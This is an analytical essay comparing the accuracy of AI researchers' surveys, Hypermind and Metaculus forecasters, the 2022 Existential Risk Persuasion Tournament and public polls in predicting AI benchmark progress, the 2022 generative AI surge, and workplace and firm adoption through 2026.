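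Researchers may have been even further off about mathematics. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that by 2059 AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and also choose which theorems to prove. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems by the middle of this year. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided that this forecast had failed, and then found the question more ambiguous than it had seemed. The 2016 wording is at least as ambiguous, because people can disagree about "routinely", "autonomously" and whether AI chose the theorems.

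The survey's Go milestone was for AI to beat the best players after training on no more games than a human plays in a lifetime. Grace and colleagues chose this harder test because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey began. They estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and that AlphaGo had trained on perhaps 100 million. Respondents gave the milestone an even chance of being reached by 2034, so it is not yet due.

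Analysts also disagree about whether the Atari milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues count it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark, but Levermore still counted it as unmet three years later. Grace and colleagues had combined the 2016 answers into a forecast with a 50% chance of the milestone being met by 2025. Zhang and colleagues used a different method and got late 2033. If the milestone was met in 2020, the forecast was five or thirteen years too late, depending on the method, but on Levermore's count it was still unresolved in 2023.

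A table of milestones already reached tends to make forecasters look too cautious, because it leaves out tasks that AI was expected to have done by now but has not. Researchers expected AI to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2019, but it had still not done so in 2022. They gave robots an even chance of folding laundry like a shop assistant by early 2022, but a year later Levermore found no robot that could. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best.

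Across all 32 tasks, the researchers got the pace of progress about right for the first six years. Levermore estimates that their forecasts implied about nine milestones would be reached by February 2023, and he counted ten that were. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as some evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest.

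A tougher comparison is a forecaster who expects nine milestones out of 32 but has no idea which, and so gives every task a 28% chance. With ten reached, that person scores

$$\frac{10}{32}(0.28-1)^2+\frac{22}{32}(0.28-0)^2\approx 0.22 .$$

The researchers barely beat this. Levermore's method counts against them, since he rounded most of their probabilities down, but the result still suggests that they predicted the field's overall pace better than which areas would advance fastest. He found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The later Putnam result indicates that it has also moved faster than they expected in mathematics.

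### The missing lay forecasts

No lay forecasts are available for these tasks, so nobody can say whether the public would have done better. AI Impacts tested its questions on paid online workers before the 2016 survey but didn't publish the dates they gave. Most of the questions in AI Impacts' list of American opinion surveys are about support, worry or expected benefit. When pollsters did ask for predictions, they usually asked for broad ones. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016) found that two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do "much of the work" now done by humans within 50 years. That forecast runs to the 2060s, and even then people could disagree about what counts as "much". Pew asked a more specific question about driverless cars in 2017, but such questions were rare.

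American adults surveyed in 2018 gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2026. That year has come, and machines still fall short of the standard, which is doing almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, because robots can't do most manual work. This is only weak evidence against a forecast made at even odds. The 2060 date from researchers surveyed in 2019 may prove the worse estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2023 a much larger survey of the field had moved the date to 2047. If machines meet the standard before 2043, halfway between 2026 and 2060, the public's date will have been closer than the researchers'.

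## Who foresaw the generative AI surge of 2022

In 2022, AI systems that generate text and pictures became much better, and then very popular. In April, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and similar generators opened to the public over the summer. In the same months, language models made sudden gains on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it had a huge audience within weeks.

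Someone could have foreseen the improvement in AI systems without foreseeing their popularity, and nearly everyone who collected forecasts before 2022 asked only about capability. OpenAI had sold developers access to language models since 2020, and ChatGPT was a fairly small step beyond the ones they already had. The main change in November 2022 was that anyone could type a question into a free web page. OpenAI called the release a research preview, and members of the team later said its popularity had surprised them.

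### The Hypermind contest

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Hypermind recruits its own forecasters, a different group from the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. Between 60 and 70 of them predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

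| Test | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Identify images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

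The forecasters were close on the two vision tests, but the scores on MATH and MMLU were both above the range they had considered 90% likely. Steinhardt (2022) described the progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted" in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on the day the question closed. If Google had waited a day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasts for later years would still have been far too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected 21% by June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%, and 52% by June 2025, which AI nearly reached three years early.

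Low pay and the limits of Hypermind's website probably do not fully explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried very hard. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members could enter any range they liked, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% by then.

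The Hypermind forecasters did expect faster progress than Steinhardt, who hired them. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions, and he was surprised that they expected it to pass 50% within four years.

Forecasts improved once people had seen the jump. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and Metaculus, the public forecasting site, had questions on the same scores. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results were close to the middle of his forecasts, with MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU, at 86.4%, at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. But Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU. Their July median was 72.5%, and the result was far outside their range.

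Metaculus users made these predictions four months before ChatGPT and eight months before GPT-4, which set the MMLU record. They had a good idea of how much language models would improve over the year, although two tests are a small sample.

### Metaculus and the date of general AI

Metaculus also asked when somebody would announce a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that could do the mathematics in the SAT college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, pass for human in conversation and explain its choices. That is much less than doing all human work, so the dates are not comparable with the researchers' dates for human-level AI. But changes in the estimate show when forecasters began to take AI progress more seriously.

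| When | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The figure for early 2020 comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those from August 2020 to 12 April 2022 come from Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and readers' replies to it. The later ones come from a blogger's running log, *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

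The estimate fell by more than ten years in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), found that most of the forecasters who commented on the fall attributed it to PaLM, a language model Google described that month. Google had trained PaLM with more computing power than earlier models, and it performed better, as research on scale had predicted. It used no important new idea. In May DeepMind described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. One forecaster moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026 because Gato combined exactly the kinds of task in the question.

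Alexander found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected the estimate very much. One possible reason is that the forecasters had already reacted to the research behind them. The estimated date moved 17 months closer between early July and 9 December, but the blogger's log has no entries between those dates, so it doesn't show how much of the change came after ChatGPT's launch. By about spring 2023, the estimate had reached January 2026, according to The Decoder.

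This is good evidence that Metaculus users recognised the surge early, but weaker evidence that they foresaw it. Their predicted date for general AI had reached 2032 in August 2020, after OpenAI published GPT-3, but they then postponed it by 15 years. Anyone who checked the site in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, would have seen the date getting later. Alexander could find almost no reason for the change, and one of the site's top 100 forecasters complained that the crowd had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field".

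The fall in April may also be partly due to new forecasters. The number of people forecasting on the question rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If the new forecasters already expected AI sooner than the others did, the estimate could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Metaculus users' wider record on AI is respectable but not outstanding. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions that compared the site's forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. A review published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, mentions a July 2021 analysis that found weak evidence that users expected AI to progress faster than it did. A forecaster who adjusted for this just before the surge would have predicted slower progress at the wrong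 time.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) accepted replies from 12 June to 3 August, during the surge. The team contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and repeated the 2016 survey's questions almost word for word. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a wider group of researchers most of the same questions.

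| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2060 date as 2059, then changed it after small corrections to the analysis. Either way, researchers had barely changed their forecast since 2016, when it was 2061. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato had all appeared by the time they answered. These releases brought the Metaculus estimate forward by more than a decade but seem to have had almost no effect on the researchers' forecast.

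Their answers about narrower tasks were worse. Alexander compared the 2022 survey with what AI had done by mid-2023, using the judgements of three people on which milestones AI had met. The judges decided that ChatGPT met five new ones:

- sorting lists much longer than any it had trained on
- answering simple factual questions better than an expert
- answering more open-ended factual questions better than an expert
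- giving good answers to questions that have no single correct answer
- explaining its moves in a computer game

The researchers' median forecasts put these five milestones between four and ten years away, but ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could build it within a year, so if the judges are right, all five were already feasible when the researchers answered. The judges' ruling on factual questions is generous, though, since the first version of ChatGPT often made things up.

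The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and would write simple Python code in 2025, four years after Codex. They may have assumed that no survey would ask about something that had already happened, and so interpreted the questions as asking for something harder, but that doesn't explain their answers on the five ChatGPT tasks.

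The 2016 respondents did better on some of the same questions. Their direct estimate of when AI would be able to write high-school history essays, 2023, was about right, whereas the 2022 respondents said 2025. Alexander suggests that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If they all did this, the expected dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, whereas fixed dates and no new information would have meant no change. The expected date for the median task was three years later, halfway between the two.

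After ChatGPT, the researchers' date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The larger pool of respondents doesn't explain this, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among those from the original two conferences. The wording of the question doesn't explain it either, because the team used the same mix of wordings in both surveys. Wording did have a large effect. In the later survey, researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, against 34 for those asked to give probabilities for fixed dates. But even 34 years is less than the combined figure in 2022.

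Forecasts for the narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved only 1.0 year earlier. Alexander counts nine of the 32 as done by mid-2023. If respondents had recognised those nine as done and kept their other dates, the average would have moved about 1.2 years earlier. This comparison is rough because Alexander combined the answers differently from Grace and colleagues. The 2023 researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their estimates for particular tasks. Many probably had no firm view behind the 2060 date, since they cut the remaining time by a third after one eventful year.

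Surveys may still understate how well researchers can forecast when they take it seriously. In 2022 Steinhardt guessed, partly from informal conversations, that the typical researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. He revised this view a year later, after AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament appeared to have done better than its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU.

### Polls taken before ChatGPT

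Pollsters asked the public much broader questions. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports an online survey of about 19,500 adults in 28 countries, conducted in November and December 2021. On average across the countries, 60% agreed that products and services using AI "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3-5 years". Those five years have now passed, and AI has become part of many people's work and study, but the question was too broad to show that the majority foresaw the surge in generative AI.

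But 49% also said that AI had *already* profoundly changed their daily life in the previous three to five years. This was a year before ChatGPT, so they must have been thinking of other things, perhaps voice assistants or recommendations on their phones. Countries where more people said AI had already changed their lives also tended to have more people who expected it to do so. In China, 73% thought it already had and 80% thought it would, compared with 36% and 46% in the United States. People who expected a profound change may mostly have been predicting that the changes they already saw would continue.

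The country differences partly reflect who answered. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) notes that the samples in twelve countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The American and British samples were more representative, and slightly under half of respondents in each country agreed.

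Ipsos also asked which parts of life AI would change most. Education came first, with 35%, and many students now use chatbots, but safety and employment were only two or three points behind. Even a correct choice shows little about what people thought AI would be able to do, because the list they chose from did not mention writing, pictures or conversation.

Pew's survey of American adults in November 2021 also can't show whether the public foresaw the surge, because it measured attitudes, which can't be scored against what happened. Pew asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI, and 37% said more concerned, against 18% more excited. It also asked how they would feel about programs that could do household chores or diagnose medical problems. Pew's next AI survey, in December 2022, came after the launch of ChatGPT.

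Before 2022, many commentators assumed that creative jobs would be among the last to be automated, but there is little evidence of whether the public agreed. When Pew asked Americans in 2017 which jobs machines would take over, its list ranged from fast-food workers to nurses but did not include artists or writers. Researchers were asked about creative work, and their forecasts were cautious but did not suggest that they thought it was safe from automation. In summer 2022, when image generators were already producing convincing pictures, their median forecast was that AI would produce a song that could pass for a new one by Taylor Swift by 2027 and write a bestselling novel by 2032.

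### Verdicts

The forecasters predicted AI capabilities best, mainly because they changed their minds sooner. In 2021 Hypermind's participants expected rapid progress on the MATH benchmark, but it came years sooner than they forecast. Metaculus users' forecasts had been moving in the wrong direction, but they reacted to the research within weeks, and by July 2022 they were forecasting the next year's scores well. The researchers surveyed that summer missed the surge while it was happening. There is no way to judge the public's foresight, because no pollster asked people when AI would be able to write an essay or draw a picture.

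There is no evidence that any of the three groups foresaw the popularity of generative AI. The Hypermind contest covered test scores and computing power. Respondents to the researchers' surveys were instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption" when they estimated the date of human-level AI, so they couldn't record an expectation that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot. Ipsos came closest with its question about daily life, but agreeing with its statement isn't foresight, because the statement didn't include a product, a number of users or a test of "profoundly". The 60% who agreed could have claimed to be right if the big change had been driverless cars, or even if little had changed.

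## Experts, superforecasters and the public in the 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI progress over the next few years, and also covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Language models made sudden gains that summer, and participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including several about AI.

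### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or risks to humanity in general. One of the organisers described the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

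Every participant had to estimate the chance of human extinction and of lesser catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions and could answer more of them.

The organisers awarded prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, a method Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer they came.

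Few participants changed their minds. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion had made little difference overall.

### The public sample

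The institute surveyed the public separately. Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the tournament's questions without giving reasons. Karger says the organisers recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The respondents were better educated than the general public but, unlike the tournament's participants, they did not work in teams or spend months discussing the questions.

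The table gives the three groups' medians on some of the long-range questions. "Extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, except in the question about the year.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Year of human extinction | 2500 | 6261 | 15,000 |
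| People born from 2023 onwards | 9 billion | 135 billion | 500 billion |
| Americans who say they are happy in 2100 | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| World population under autocracy in 2100 | 60% | 55% | 65.5% |

Nobody can score these answers yet, but some of the public's contradict each other. The public expected humanity to last nearly five centuries, but at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, it would take only about 70 years to reach 9 billion births.

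The respondents' small probabilities also depended heavily on how the organisers asked. The institute went back to them with a list of rare events and the true odds of each, such as dying from a lightning strike. The median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI then fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "very unlikely" each time, with no particular number in mind. By 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how much those groups' low figures depend on the format.

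### The forecasts that AI overtook

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred. Three are scores on tests of language models: MATH and MMLU, which the Hypermind contest had also used, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems achieved that in July 2025. (Two AI researchers had also made a public bet on it.)

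| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The percentages in the first three rows are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. On that reading, a median forecast that matched the result exactly would appear as 50%. The experts came close on QuALITY, at 43.5%, and missed modestly on MMLU, at 25%. The superforecasters were further off, giving scores as high as the actual ones a chance of between 5% and 10% on both MATH and MMLU. The Olympiad result surprised both groups.

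The superforecasters were also slow to take in the latest research. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* shows that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had missed Minerva's record of 50%, which Google announced close to the first deadline. Some may have run out of time, and the experts may have done better just because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages, when at least one participant cited the poor results of the Hypermind contest as a warning. Their final forecasts were still lower than those of the AI experts, whose median for 2024 was about 80%.

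### The Olympiad forecasts under two scores

The tournament asked for the year in which AI would first win Olympiad gold. Treating "by 2025" as a yes-or-no event that happened, the Brier scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Experts: } & (0.086-1)^2 \approx 0.84\\
\text{Superforecasters: } & (0.023-1)^2 \approx 0.95 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The logarithmic penalty is the log score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better here too:

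$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Experts: } & -\ln 0.086 \approx 2.45\\
\text{Superforecasters: } & -\ln 0.023 \approx 3.77 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Both groups did much worse than someone who said 50%, who would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. The superforecasters' Brier score was only 14% higher than the experts', but their logarithmic penalty was 54% higher.

The Brier score depends on a forecast's distance from certainty, which was similar for both groups, at 91.4 percentage points for the experts and 97.7 for the superforecasters. The gap between their logarithmic penalties depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

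The ratio of the two forecasts is a better guide to whom to trust than the Brier scores, which make the evidence look weaker than it is. Someone who had thought the true chance was equally likely to be 8.6% or 2.3% should favour the experts' 8.6% by 3.7 to 1 after the gold medal, which is moderate evidence for the experts' figure.

If AI had not reached gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better on both measures. Over many questions where each group gave the same probability as it did here, the superforecasters would have the lower average logarithmic penalty if fewer than about one in 21 of the events happened.

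### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all the settled questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant.

If the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but equally accurate overall, they must have been more accurate on other topics. One was climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more.

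| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts therefore expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but they were more accurate only on AI. Presumably, most of the people who forecast hydrogen prices were not the ones who forecast language models. But specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own technology, whatever it is, in which case the AI experts' better result partly reflects a general optimism that happened to be right.

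Typical participants in either group were no more accurate than simple rules that predict no change or a continuation of the trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on both. AI benchmarks changed faster. A forecast of no change from the summer of 2022 would have put the MATH record at 50% a year later, but it reached nearly 70% within that year. The rules' good overall result is therefore a poor reason to predict no change for AI.

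The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest gap between the groups, so on these questions combining forecasts mattered much more than which group made them. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

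The public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical respondent at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The participants had months to read, argue and revise, which may explain part of the gap. Combining the public's answers might also have made them more accurate, as it did for the participants.

The institute's summary reports the public's accuracy only across all subjects, not for AI separately. A group that expects a lot of change would lose points on rare events and slow-moving quantities, but might do well on questions about language models. The public's shortfall of 1.82 standard deviations is good evidence that quick lay forecasts are poor in general, but it can't show that the public was worse than the superforecasters on AI.

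### How strong the evidence on AI is

The experts gave the higher probability in all four AI cases. If the cases were independent yes-or-no events, the four ratios in the table would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

But the four results are far from independent, because better language models raised all three test scores together and the Olympiad result came from further progress in the same kind of system. Together, they are therefore probably much closer in evidential weight to a single case, between 2 and 4 to 1, than to 65 to 1.

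The experts' medians may also be based on very few people. About 30 AI experts estimated the risk of catastrophe, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI and five answered a question about artificial general intelligence. If as few answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the median noticeably.

These experts were also not typical of AI researchers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably unusually interested in where AI was heading. By contrast, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey that summer,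 who did not foresee the surge, had been chosen only for their publications.

A few participants may have had inside information. One wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public did, and had therefore declined to answer that question. Others may have used inside information in their forecasts, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

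None of this fully accounts for the superforecasters' errors. They had months to consider the experts' arguments and could earn money for accuracy, yet they gave a 2.3% probability to something that happened. The tournament is some evidence that their forecasting skill only partly carries over to AI.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped near-term results would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but so far they haven't. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero.

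In an earlier result, participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower chances of catastrophe. Hadshar suggested that this would be a reason to give the lower estimates more weight if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events. But the superforecasters did better at this task because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. Participants who were more accurate on the settled questions were no less worried than the rest.

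The link may be missing partly because people who disagreed about 2100 largely agreed about 2024. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two groups make similar forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. It is also hard to tell individuals apart with 38 questions, many about events that almost everyone thought unlikely.

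A follow-up study casts doubt on whether better short-run questions would help much. The institute brought together 22 people for a debate between a group that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best single question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

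The next large group of XPT questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI experts' median forecast was 9% and the superforecasters' was 1%, so a "yes" would produce a larger gap between the groups' logarithmic scores than the Olympiad question did.

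## How fast people and firms took up generative AI, against forecasts

Anyone scoring a forecast of AI adoption has to decide which measure it refers to, because surveys give different figures. A 2023 prediction that half of American workers would be using AI in their jobs by early 2026 would have matched Gallup's February 2026 poll, which found exactly 50%. A survey by three economists put the share at 43% in the same quarter. The Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers, and only about 18% of them said in February that they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

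### What counts as using AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. The table shows figures for generative AI use in spring 2026 alongside the Census Bureau's figure for firms in late May.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all, for work or anything else | 62% |
| Adults who use it every week | About 55% |
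| Adults who use it every day | About 15% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Firms that used any kind of AI in the past two weeks | 20.6% |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saved | 2.2% |

The 62% comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which also reports that nearly 90% of users use the tools every week and a quarter every day. Multiplying these shares by 62% gives the weekly and daily rows. The share of workers who use generative AI for their job comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has their figures for the past week and for hours, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every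 two weeks* tabulates the Census results.

The share of hours is much lower than the share of workers because most people who use AI use it for a small part of the week. If 39.2% of workers used it and it helped with 6.3% of all hours, it helped the average user for about a sixth of their working time. Forecasts that "40% of workers will use AI" and that "AI will assist 6% of work" can therefore describe the same economy, although the first sounds like a much bigger change.

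The figure for firms is low partly because the Census Bureau counts a business with three employees the same as one with 30,000, and most businesses are tiny. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the results down by firm size. Averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

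Size can't be the whole explanation, because other surveys find much higher use than the Census Bureau does even among large firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Executives may count occasional use by a few employees that the person filling in a Census form may not know about. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a business payments company.

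### The path since 2023

Gallup has one of the longest series on workers' use of AI. It shows the share of U.S. workers using AI rising from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* notes that the 50% includes everyone who used AI in some form over a year. Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 13% used it daily.

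Bick and his co-authors started later and found slower growth. In the third quarter of 2024, 33.3% of workers used generative AI for their job. The share fell to 31.0% in the next quarter and has risen every quarter since. Use of any kind, including outside work, was at 45% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab mentions a survey that found a recent fall in use at work.

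Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. That is lower than the economists' figure for the previous summer, but Pew's figure includes people over 64 and covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI's worldwide counts have grown much faster. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

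The Census Bureau's series requires the most care to interpret because the bureau has changed its question twice. Willison lists the three wordings. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports the results for the original wording, and Kent Applied reports the later results.

| What the bureau asked whether the firm had used | First reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 |
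| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any function | 24.2%, mid-October 2026 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 |

The jump from about 10% to 17.3% came from the new question, which let firms say yes if they used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts. The term "Super Intelligence", which the bureau introduced after an executive order in September 2026, has made no obvious difference so far.

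Just before the first change, some observers thought adoption had stalled. Use among the largest firms had slipped from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published that November, estimated that the employment-weighted share had fallen to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the broader question, use among the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The earlier dip may have been real, but it was a poor predictor of use in the following year.

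### What firms and analysts expected

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months, so their forecasts can be checked against later results from the same survey. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms were using AI, and the bureau's researchers reported that firms' answers implied a rise to about 6.6% by early autumn.

Firms' AI adoption rate was roughly 6% in September 2024, based on a rate of about 10% a year later and the 68% growth over that year reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The rate had risen by about half of the 1.2 percentage points that firms expected. A forecast of no change would have been off by about as much, but too low.

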